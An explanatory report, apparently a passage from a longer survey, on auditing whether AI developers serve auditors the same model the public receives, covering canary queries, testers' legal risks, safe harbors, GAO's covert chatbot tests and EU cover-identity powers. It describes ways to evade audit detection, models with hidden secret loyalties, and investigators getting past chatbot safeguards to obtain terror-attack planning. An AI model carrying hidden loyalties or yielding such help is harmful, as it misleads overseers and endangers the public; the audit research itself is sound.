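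One proposal for auditing services that guess gender from names is to calibrate with outside sources such as a national census. For language models, *KBF* (2026) sets the expected rate of disagreement from repeated runs of a reference model. The auditor of a chatbot could instead send the same prompts from several undeclared accounts and count how often the production service's answers differ. That gives a minimum for the expected disagreement between the audit endpoint and the app, because legitimate differences between the two add to it. The developer may well explain those differences honestly, but the auditor should test the explanation rather than accept the developer's estimate of their effect, for example by asking for an audit endpoint with the production system prompt.

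The auditor also has to trust the second source. If the developer recognises the undeclared account, as Uber recognised inspectors' phones, it can give both sources the same compliant answers and pass the audit.

### The method in simulation

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their method in a simulation, with no real company, chatbot or audit endpoint. They used UCI Adult, a dataset drawn from US census records. The production system was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. It gave women positive results at 24 percent of the rate for men. On the audit endpoint, the simulated developer changed 32 percent of women's negative results to positive, enough to pass the 80 percent rule.

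The auditor cross-checked 127 of its 750 queries against the production system, guessing gender from French first names with 94.2 percent accuracy. These cross-checks exposed the manipulation 70 percent of the time. With about 340 cross-checks, the auditor caught it every time but had fewer queries left for estimating fairness, which made that estimate less precise.

The 32 percent rate covers only women with negative results, but the detection formula requires the share of all cross-checked answers that the developer altered. Someone planning a real audit who put 32 percent into the formula would get a detection rate of almost 100 percent, far above the 70 percent in the simulation. The paper's printed definition of the 32 percent rate is also reversed, since it counts positive results that became negative.

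Detection depended on how the developer cheated. The auditor caught it 80 percent of the time when it flipped each woman's negative result with a fixed probability, and 57 percent of the time when it raised all the women's scores a little. Detection fell to 37 percent when the developer flipped the results of only the women who had come closest to a positive one. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that two sources make it possible to detect any manipulation large enough to fool a single-source auditor. That is true in principle, but almost two-thirds of audits of this size would have missed the last method.

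The other simulation used COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records, and a production system so biased that the developer had to alter a large share of its answers. The auditor detected the manipulation nearly every time. The method is therefore weakest when the production system is only moderately unfair, because the developer then needs to alter fewer answers.

### Small alterations and canary queries

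A developer can sometimes pass an audit it would otherwise fail by changing very few answers. Godinot and colleagues describe an audit of 400 questions, 200 about each of two groups, in which the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is one percentage point over the limit. Each changed answer moves a group's rate by half a point, so changing two answers is enough to pass. If only 40 of the questions were about one group, changing one answer about that group would be enough.

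To catch such changes, an auditor can plant canary queries, whose true production answers the auditor already knows from elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues mention the public API as one place to get those answers. The auditor asks the production service first, hides the same questions among the others on the audit endpoint, and catches the developer if it changes the answer to any of them. They give the probability of detection as

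1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of audit questions, m the number of answers the developer alters, k the number of canaries, and q the probability that the developer fails to recognise a canary. With 400 questions, 20 canaries and a developer who recognises none of them, the auditor has a 99.7 percent chance of catching 100 altered answers but only a 9.5 percent chance of catching two. Even 100 canaries, a quarter of the whole audit, would raise the second figure to just 39 percent.

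This could matter for secret loyalties. If a model openly favours its principal in one answer out of 200, the developer has to alter only about two answers in an audit of 400 questions. Godinot and colleagues propose a cryptographic protocol that hides the audit questions in a larger set, so the developer has to alter many more answers to be confident of passing.

Canaries must also look like the other questions. If the developer recognises half the canaries, the chance of catching 100 altered answers drops from 99.7 to 93 percent, and if it recognises all of them, they are useless.

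In the formula, a single wrong canary counts as proof, which makes sense for software that always gives the same answer to the same question. With a chatbot whose honest answers differ 6 percent of the time, at least one of 20 canaries would be wrong in 71 percent of honest audits. To keep false accusations below 5 percent, the auditor would have to require four mismatches, and would then detect the alteration of 100 answers about 85 percent of the time. Altering two answers would barely raise the chance of an accusation. The auditor can recover some of the lost statistical power by asking the production service each candidate question many times beforehand and keeping only those whose answer never changes.

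## Legal risks and safe harbors for independent testers

An auditor who wants a second source usually has to open an account and accept the provider's terms of service, which often forbid part of what the auditor plans to do. The provider can close the account and, in some circumstances, sue. Criminal charges are much less likely, though some tests come close to breaking criminal law. An auditor who registers under a real name and asks which accounting program a clinic should buy risks little beyond losing the account, but one who forges credentials to reach restricted features, or asks an image model for illegal pictures, could be in serious legal trouble.

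### What the terms prohibit

The most direct ban is in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025. OpenAI prohibits customers from "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Read broadly, the first phrase covers any safety audit that OpenAI did not request. Whether it also covers comparing two endpoints with harmless questions about accounting software is less clear.

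Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have no equivalent clause, but they forbid users from bypassing the company's protective measures. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, prohibits jailbreaking and adversarial prompting (wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards). Only members of an official red team (a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and people with "our official written consent" may circumvent safeguards. xAI's earlier *Acceptable Use Policy* required only "our official blessing". Google's general terms prohibit the same kinds of prompting outside the company's own testing programs.

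| Company | Date of terms | Safety testing | Identity | Automated access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 29, 2025 (usage policies); January 1, 2026 (consumer terms) | No "unsolicited safety testing" | "Accurate and complete information" | No extracting output "automatically or programmatically" from consumer services |
| Anthropic | October 8, 2025 | No bypassing of "protective measures" | "Correct, current, and complete" details | No "bot, script, or otherwise" without an API key |
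| Google | May 22, 2024 | No adversarial prompting outside Google's own programs | No fake accounts | No automated access against a site's machine-readable instructions |
| SpaceXSI | August 14, 2026 | No "adversarial prompting" | No "creating fake accounts" | No "using bots to access" the service |

Consumer terms rarely mention benchmarking, but an undated xAI agreement forbids business customers from using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. Taken literally, this prohibits a statistical comparison of two endpoints, even if the questions are harmless.

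OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's terms, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026, updated October 27) all require accurate registration details, but their registration clauses do not require customers to explain why they are asking a question. A researcher can therefore register truthfully without disclosing the audit, but registering as an invented clinic manager breaks the terms.

Borrowing someone else's account doesn't solve the problem. All three companies forbid consumers to share their login details, and OpenAI bars business customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. A volunteer could instead type the auditor's questions into their own account, but that is slow.

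Automating tests can also breach a company's terms. Companies sell API access so that customers can send questions by program, but auditors often need to check the chat app. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit using a script to type prompts into the app and save the answers. Few people would want to repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison of apps and APIs without a script.

The rules for using the same model can also depend on where a user accesses it. SpaceXSI's consumer terms do not cover Grok inside X, where X's own terms apply. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's 2026 terms treat jailbreaking and prompt injection as misuse. OpenAI and SpaceXSI also have separate terms for Europe.

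### Suspended accounts

The most likely penalty for independent testers is losing their accounts, which a company can impose without going to court. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers involved, so outsiders cannot judge how common such suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons. It also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

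The one case the paper names is that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. He had tested Midjourney's image generator for what he and Gary Marcus called visual plagiarism, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars. Opening another account was also difficult, because Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses.

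OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI now all let users appeal suspensions. An appeal helps an undeclared auditor less than an ordinary customer, because the obvious defence, that the account was used for an audit, tells the developer whose account it is. SpaceXSI can suspend users without notice "at our sole discretion". It also bars anyone it has previously removed, so an auditor who returns with a second account breaks the terms again. A suspension also interrupts repeated tests, perhaps just as the service is changing.

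The best-documented dispute of this kind involved New York University's Ad Observatory, run by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to tools they used for other research.

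Facebook said it acted to protect users' privacy and comply with a Federal Trade Commission order. Samuel Levine, the Commission's acting head of consumer protection, publicly disputed that explanation, writing that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. It was unclear whose data the extension collected besides the volunteers', although the researchers said the others were advertisers, whose names were already public. But Facebook could cut off the researchers' access before anyone settled the question.

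### Breach of contract

Breaking terms of service is a civil matter, and a company that sues for damages normally has to show that the breach caused it a loss. A few thousand questions at the normal price cause little loss. A small nonprofit may worry more about the cost of defending a lawsuit than about the damages it would likely owe. The company may also ask a court to order the testing stopped.

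Courts do enforce such terms against fake accounts. LinkedIn fought a long case against hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from public profiles. hiQ won important rulings on computer-misuse law, but in November 2022 a federal court in California found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had created false profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A court might have more sympathy for an academic auditor than for a company collecting data for a commercial product, but good intentions would not release the auditor from the contract.

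In a comparable case, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on X, partly for collecting data in breach of X's terms. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit and found that X had brought it to punish the group for its criticism. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter researchers. A 2023 article that Longpre and colleagues cite reports that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them.

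Companies aren't always sure what their own terms cover. When Meta's contractors posed as minors to test rival chatbots, Character.AI said this breached its terms, while Google could not determine whether the tests broke its own, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*.

### Computer-misuse law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. Violations can be crimes, and companies can also sue, though they must generally show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. If breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorized access, people could be prosecuted for giving a false name on a form.

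In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the access provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. They feared prosecution because the sites' terms prohibited fake accounts. The court dismissed the case because their plan was not a crime under the access provision.

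This is the US case closest to an AI audit with fake accounts, but it doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't protect anyone from claims for breach of contract.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as particular files or databases, and that a bad purpose is not enough. It compared the question to whether a gate is up or down. It also warned that the government's reading could make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook.

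An auditor who uses a fake account on a public chatbot asks questions that any customer may ask, so the gate appears to be open. But in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether contracts and policies can too. The auditor's position is much weaker if the false details give access to something that ordinary customers cannot reach. For instance, OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's advanced security features to selected users, and someone who got them by inventing a job at a security firm would have passed through a gate by deception.

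Continuing to test a service after the company has sent a warning can increase an auditor's legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and evading a technical block. Lawyers disagree about how much of that reasoning still holds after *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). An auditor who receives such a letter should stop and get legal advice before opening another account.

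In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its announcement added that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites does not, by itself, warrant federal charges. That makes federal prosecution for an ordinary fake test account unlikely. But a later administration can withdraw the policy, and it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing.

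The part about research also covers less than AI auditors might hope, because it defines good-faith research as looking for a security flaw or vulnerability. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programs for outsiders to report security flaws, as saying the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A secret loyalty that an engineer hid in a model might well count as a security flaw. A developer that quietly serves a cheaper model cheats its customers, but that is harder to call a vulnerability.

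Developers have already described outside testing of their models as hacking. Longpre and colleagues point out that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI made that argument to get claims against it dismissed, and the allegation does not establish that prompting a chatbot violates the CFAA.

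### Anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, prohibits breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Companies can sue over violations, and deliberate violations for financial gain can be crimes. A model's software may be a copyrighted work, and a developer might argue that its filters or account checks are locks. Asking ordinary questions through an account doesn't break a lock, and registering under a false name probably doesn't either. Defeating an identity check or a block on bots comes closer to doing so.

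Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to this ban. An existing exemption covers security research, but when the software runs on someone else's computers, the researcher needs the owner's permission, which makes the exemption nearly useless for undeclared tests of a hosted chatbot. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee supported extending the protection to AI safety research.

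The Office accepted that the research mattered but declined, finding that the researchers' main difficulties, such as losing their accounts, came from the companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption from Section 1201 would not have changed that. The decision leaves the legal position on fake accounts largely unchanged, since auditors did not get an exemption but the Office did not hold that a false registration breaks a technical lock. The next round is due to end in 2027.

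### Liability for what the model produces

Knowingly asking a model for certain material can be a crime, even if the purpose is to test its safeguards. The risk is greatest with image and video generators, because sexual images of children are illegal in many countries regardless of who makes them. OpenAI monitors its services for attempts to create such material, and SpaceXSI reports suspected cases to a national clearing house, but neither can tell an undeclared tester from an offender.

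A company can promise not to sue testers, but it cannot grant them immunity from criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments issue guidelines or create legal protections for such testing. Auditors who only want to know whether two endpoints match can avoid this risk by asking harmless questions, which are enough for the comparison.

Auditors also face a less obvious risk of lawsuits from third parties. For example, a chatbot might falsely accuse an accounting firm of fraud. If an auditor testing the chatbot publishes the answer without making clear that it is false, the firm could sue both the auditor and the developer. Anthropic's terms require users to cover its losses, including reasonable legal fees, arising from their access to the service. SpaceXSI's terms impose much the same requirement on all users. OpenAI's consumer terms impose it only on businesses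 and organisations, but many auditors work for one.

Training a classifier to tell the two endpoints' answers apart may also raise a contractual problem. Anthropic bans using its services to develop competing products, "including to develop or train" machine-learning models. A small classifier does not compete with Claude in any ordinary sense, but the clause is worded loosely enough that a cautious auditor would ask a lawyer.

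### Researchers' access to data in the European Union

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on their websites or apps. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU. The researchers may work at a university or a nonprofit, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.

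The Commission enforced this duty in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected to terms of service that stopped eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves.

The article covers chatbots only in part. It applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, but the duties do not apply unless the Commission designates the service. It is easier to argue that the article covers Grok's public answers on X, because X is already designated and anyone can read those answers.

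Even for a designated service, a chatbot's answer in a private conversation is not public data. Article 40(12) might help a researcher collect thousands of Grok's public replies, which would be a useful second source, but it gives nobody the right to open a false account or send a chatbot test questions. Another part of Article 40 lets vetted researchers request non-public data through a regulator, but the platform prepares that data, which raises the same problem as an audit endpoint.

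### Proposals for a safe harbor

The usual remedy in computer security is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith testers who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues propose two for AI, one legal and one technical, because a developer that promises not to sue testers can still suspend their accounts.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to threaten or sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under Section 1201 and waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researchers, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's policies let the company alone decide who was acting in good faith, and Longpre and colleagues consider it essential to end this practice.

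Under the technical safe harbor, a company would promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would review research proposals through an independent process and reinstate accounts it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for 90 days after reporting it.

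*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard form for outsiders to report flaws. It also asks developers to run disclosure programs that cover much more than security bugs and to give legal protection to those who report. Because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's model, the paper calls for a way to pass reports on to other affected companies. A tester who finds that the production model differs from the audited one could report it through such a program. But if the developer substituted the model on purpose, an early report would give it time to restore the audited version before anyone else checked.

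In a press release of January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which turns some of these ideas into a ready-made policy. Companies that adopt it recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant "limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service". They also support researchers if others sue over authorised research. The policy covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a firm that builds an app on someone else's model cannot authorise attacks on the model itself.

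HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. Each company has to opt in, and opting in does not change which systems its program covers, so a tester could see the badge on a company's page and still find that its chatbot is out of scope. The announcement also does not mention keeping accounts open, the protection an undeclared auditor is most likely to need.

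### Objections from developers

Developers worry that malicious users will call themselves researchers. A request for instructions to make a pathogen looks the same whether it comes from a biosecurity laboratory or a terrorist. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection they propose depends on conduct, so anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules cannot claim it. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for an account that is extracting dangerous information now, since a later review cannot take the information back.

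For that reason the paper also suggests that universities, nonprofits or a public body should vet researchers in advance. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for Meta's social media data. Under the paper's scheme, approved organisations would authorise their own researchers and answer for any misuse, and the developer could trace the researchers' traffic to their API keys. Dangerous tests may need such a system, but it would not work for an anonymous comparison, because the developer could recognise the researchers.

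The paper's alternative, independent review of bans after they happen, suits undeclared accounts much better. Testers would behave like ordinary customers and identify themselves only if the company suspended them. They would then lose their anonymity, but the answers they had already collected would remain valid. This should be enough for most comparisons, which don't require testers to ask for anything dangerous.

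Facebook cited privacy as its reason for acting against the NYU researchers. That objection is weaker when auditors ask their own questions through their own accounts, because they rarely see anyone else's information. A model may still repeat personal details from its training data. Longpre and colleagues would require a tester who finds such data to stop, report it and delete all copies.

The third worry is that competitors will copy models by training their own on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A developer that sees many new accounts sending systematic questions has good reason to be suspicious. An audit usually needs far fewer questions, often hundreds or thousands. The proposed legal safe harbor waives the terms only for research, so it would not protect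 a competitor that used the answers to build a product. However, the developer may have trouble telling a competitor from a researcher before the product appears.

### Adoption by late 2026

According to Stanford HAI's summary of the study by Longpre and colleagues, none of the seven developers studied offered independent testers comprehensive protection in 2024. OpenAI had gone furthest. After reading an early draft of the study, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious safety and abuse risks that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

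These bounty programs are in tension with OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing. A tester who follows the bounty's rules can argue that OpenAI solicited the test. An auditor who secretly compares the production service with an audit endpoint can rely on that argument only if the rules cover such comparisons.

CyberScoop reported in 2026 that Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing done solely to find a vulnerability the researcher can report, and that the company asks researchers to coordinate with it before publishing. A new version of Anthropic's usage policy takes effect on November 12, 2026. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a policy tracker, the new version lets people doing authorised cybersecurity or life-science work apply for adjusted safeguards. Applicants have to identify themselves to Anthropic.

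Google has run a bug bounty for its AI products since October 2025, but the program pays for security flaws and excludes jailbreaks. SpaceXSI still requires testers to belong to an official red team or have written consent.

HackerOne's announcement did not name any company that had adopted its AI safe harbor. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to enable the AI safe harbor separately. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. The OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI consumer terms contain no promise to keep an undeclared auditor's account open.

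## Covert testing by public authorities

Private testers who open undeclared accounts can lose them or face a lawsuit, and they usually lack the official mandate that some public bodies have. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling the companies that run them. Regulators in the European Union are allowed to buy products and services under a false identity, but it is less clear whether they can use that power on AI models.

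### How GAO ran its test

GAO released its findings on November 18, 2026, in report GAO-27-108814. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI tools. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO used survey and web-traffic data to pick four widely used American platforms: Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving mass casualties and two to one involving economic harm. The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). They used paid US accounts, and the developers did not know about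 the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

Safeguards on all four platforms blocked some requests. The investigators got past them on every platform and needed less than 12 hours on each to obtain information that could help an attacker. GAO then consulted outside experts, who found the results largely viable.

GAO withheld its prompts and methods for safety reasons. It also labelled the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product did what. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

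The test covered only the public side of these services, but other parts of the US government have access to the developers' side. The Reuters article *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, by Rozen and Godoy, describes a programme that gives government scientists access to unreleased models. A team that sent the same prompts through both routes would be carrying out the two-source audit that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose. GAO's unpublished prompts could serve as canary queries because GAO knows how the production services answered them, but only while the companies kept serving the same versions.

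### What four tests can establish

GAO wanted to know whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help from these platforms, and a single success on each is enough to show that one could. It is very weak evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. A common rule is to reject a possible success rate only if it would produce a result like the observed one less than 5 percent of the time. By that rule, one success in one attempt excludes only rates below 5 percent. Four successes in four attempts would exclude rates below about 47 percent, but only if all four platforms and both scenarios were equally difficult.

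Anthropic objected that GAO ran too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed. Suppose one platform's safeguards fail in 90 percent of attempts and another's in 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, GAO would have needed more than 30 attempts on each platform. At up to 12 hours per attempt, testing each platform could have taken about nine working weeks.

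Random assignment prevented GAO from deliberately giving a particular company the harder scenario, but four platforms were too few for it to make the two groups comparable. There are only six ways to assign two platforms to each scenario, so the two platforms with the weakest safeguards had a one-in-three chance of being assigned the same one.

Comparing an audit endpoint with a production service takes much less work than testing safeguards, because the auditor can use short, harmless questions instead of long attempts to defeat the safeguards.

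### The companies' replies

Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had no baseline for what its investigators could have done without AI, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots helped them. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO acknowledged a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Such a comparison would give the same task to two groups, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine.

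The investigators had combined ChatGPT's answers with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI also objected that the report did not consistently show which details came from which source. In response, GAO pointed to the report's description of its methods. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure ChatGPT's contribution, but GAO's narrower claim, that ChatGPT provided information an attacker could use, doesn't depend on where the rest of the plan came from.

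SpaceXSI, which the coverage calls SpaceXAI, told GAO that its moderation differs between types of account, and that paid US accounts like GAO's have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. This suggests that the investigators met lighter moderation than many other users would. A French regulator with a free account might therefore see different behavior from Grok than GAO did, even if the company wasn't trying to deceive either of them. Auditors need to sample each type of account they want to describe, and a difference between one account and the audit endpoint may just reflect this policy.

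All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI offered some evidence by rerunning the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. It reported that Astra generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. OpenAI also said that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts that led to them.

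Nobody outside OpenAI verified this replay. The replay also used a fixed list of requests, whereas a person trying to get past a safeguard tries something else after each refusal. Even if the results were independently verified, Astra could refuse every old prompt and still comply with an investigator who adapted to its answers. A replay on a newer model also can't show what customers received in the spring. GAO could get better evidence by having investigators repeat the test on Astra through new undeclared accounts.

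Averages can also hide the failures that matter. One company, which FedScoop does not name, told GAO that of more than 300 prompts, about a third received benign answers and a third were refused, while others led to safer suggestions. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" said Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, but he added that the investigators still got what they were after. If OpenAI's three bad responses were the only ones among its 325, they made up less than 1 percent. An auditor comparing average refusal rates on two endpoints could easily miss a difference that small.

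Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings. It asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had good reason not to publish its prompts, but without them outsiders cannot check its account. GAO could let a few cleared experts from outside the agency and the companies examine the full transcripts.

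### A suspended account and missing chats

One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, too late to affect the results. If it had done so halfway through, GAO might have lost access to everything it had not yet saved. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

Scripps News's reporting suggests that both platforms that removed material were in the economic-harm scenario. The topic may have triggered the removals, although two such platforms would be in the same scenario by chance one time in three.

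Auditors should save each answer as it appears, with the time, the account and the model name shown on the screen, because the audited developer can edit the chat history it stores. They can also give a third party a cryptographic hash of each day's records, a short code that will no longer match the files if anyone alters them. If the developer later disputes an answer, the auditor can show that the record hasn't changed since the third party received the hash.

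### European powers to buy under a false name

GAO made no recommendations because its review covered private products, not a government agency. European authorities, by contrast, can order companies to correct violations. Two EU regulations let national authorities collect evidence without identifying themselves. The EU's 2024 AI Act provides a separate way to examine general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude.

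| Legal basis | Who can use it | Cover identity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14 | National market surveillance authorities | Yes, to acquire samples | Products under listed EU laws, and AI systems through the AI Act |
| Regulation 2017/2394, Article 9 | National consumer authorities | Yes, where necessary for test purchases | Goods and services that may break EU consumer law |
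| AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission's AI Office | Not mentioned | General-purpose AI models |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) mainly covers physical products such as toys and machinery. It gives authorities the power "to acquire product samples, including under a cover identity", and to inspect and reverse-engineer them. They must use the power proportionately, and a member state may require them to get court approval first. Authorities in one country can use evidence gathered in another without further formalities. Authorities must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before ordering it to act, but by then they have already collected their samples.

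The second, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), covers cooperation between consumer authorities. According to a European Parliament summary, these authorities' minimum powers include making test purchases of goods or services, under a cover identity where necessary. Authorities from several countries can also use these powers in coordinated checks called sweeps. A sweep of a chatbot could compare the answers it gives to accounts in different countries in the same week.

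Consumer law applies fairly well to ordinary model substitution. A company that sells access to one model but delivers a cheaper one may be misleading its customers, and a test purchase could provide evidence of that. Consumer law might also cover a chatbot that secretly promotes one accounting firm, but it is less clear how it would cover a model that secretly advances the interests of a politician or a foreign state.

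### Whether the power reaches general-purpose models

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, from an AI system built on it, such as the ChatGPT app. Article 74 applies the 2019 regulation to AI systems by requiring authorities to treat them as products. It also allows authorities to use the sampling power remotely, which seems to describe opening an account on a chatbot.

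Article 75, in its original 2024 wording, gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems built by the same company as their model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. These powers should let the AI Office test such a chatbot under a cover identity to see whether it complies with the Act, including its ban on certain harmful forms of manipulation. Later amendments may change who holds this power.

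The Act has separate duties for the model itself, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's information is insufficient. The Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

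An Article 92 request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, so the developer knows who is asking and why. Any access the developer then provides is an audit endpoint. The article does not mention a cover identity or require the Commission to check the model it receives against the production service.

The cover-identity power therefore appears to apply to the chatbot but not to the model on its own. That may be enough, since the public uses the chatbot. The AI Office could request access to the model under Article 92, sample the chatbot covertly under the 2019 regulation, and compare the two. But it would have to justify the covert sampling by a duty that applies to the chatbot as an AI system, and a developer could argue that the Office was really investigating the model. That argument has some force, and only the EU's courts could settle it.

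The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to provide access to the model under evaluation. Giving the Commission a doctored or different model instead would arguably count as such a failure.

### Paying for the account

European authorities have had trouble using their cover identities. The Dutch Ministry of Finance, in *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (2024), told the Commission that Dutch regulators could not make online purchases without the seller learning who they were. EU anti-money-laundering rules require banks to send correct payer information with a payment. The Dutch had considered gift cards, anonymous credit cards, employees' own bank accounts and outside buyers, but found no permanent solution.

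European Commission officials had suggested giving the investigators false passports or identity cards, which the Dutch considered disproportionate and impractical. The ministry wanted an exception in the payment rules instead. A Commission official replied in *Letter from Ministry of Finance, Netherlands re the power of authorities* (2024) that the money-laundering rules do not stop member states from making purchases under a cover identity. The official promised no exception, but said that the Commission would evaluate the 2019 regulation in 2026 and report on the payment rules by June 2027.

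The Commission may be right about the law, but a bank transfer that shows the regulator's name can still reveal the investigator. Uber's staff looked for this kind of clue in customers' payment cards. Regulators can avoid the problem by using free accounts, but then they can test only the service that free users receive.

### Audit mandates and embedded evaluators

A law can require outside audits without requiring anyone to sample the production service. An auditor can check whether a company follows its published safety policy by reading documents and interviewing staff. Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 law on AI auditors therefore help with substitution only if they require auditors to confirm that the model they examined is the one the public receives. If a law lets auditors confirm this by asking the developer, it adds little to the audits that companies already arrange voluntarily.

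In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would match that commitment. Embedded evaluators might see information that customers cannot, such as records of which build runs on the production servers. But the developer controls those records, so embedded evaluators do not replace sampling the service from outside.

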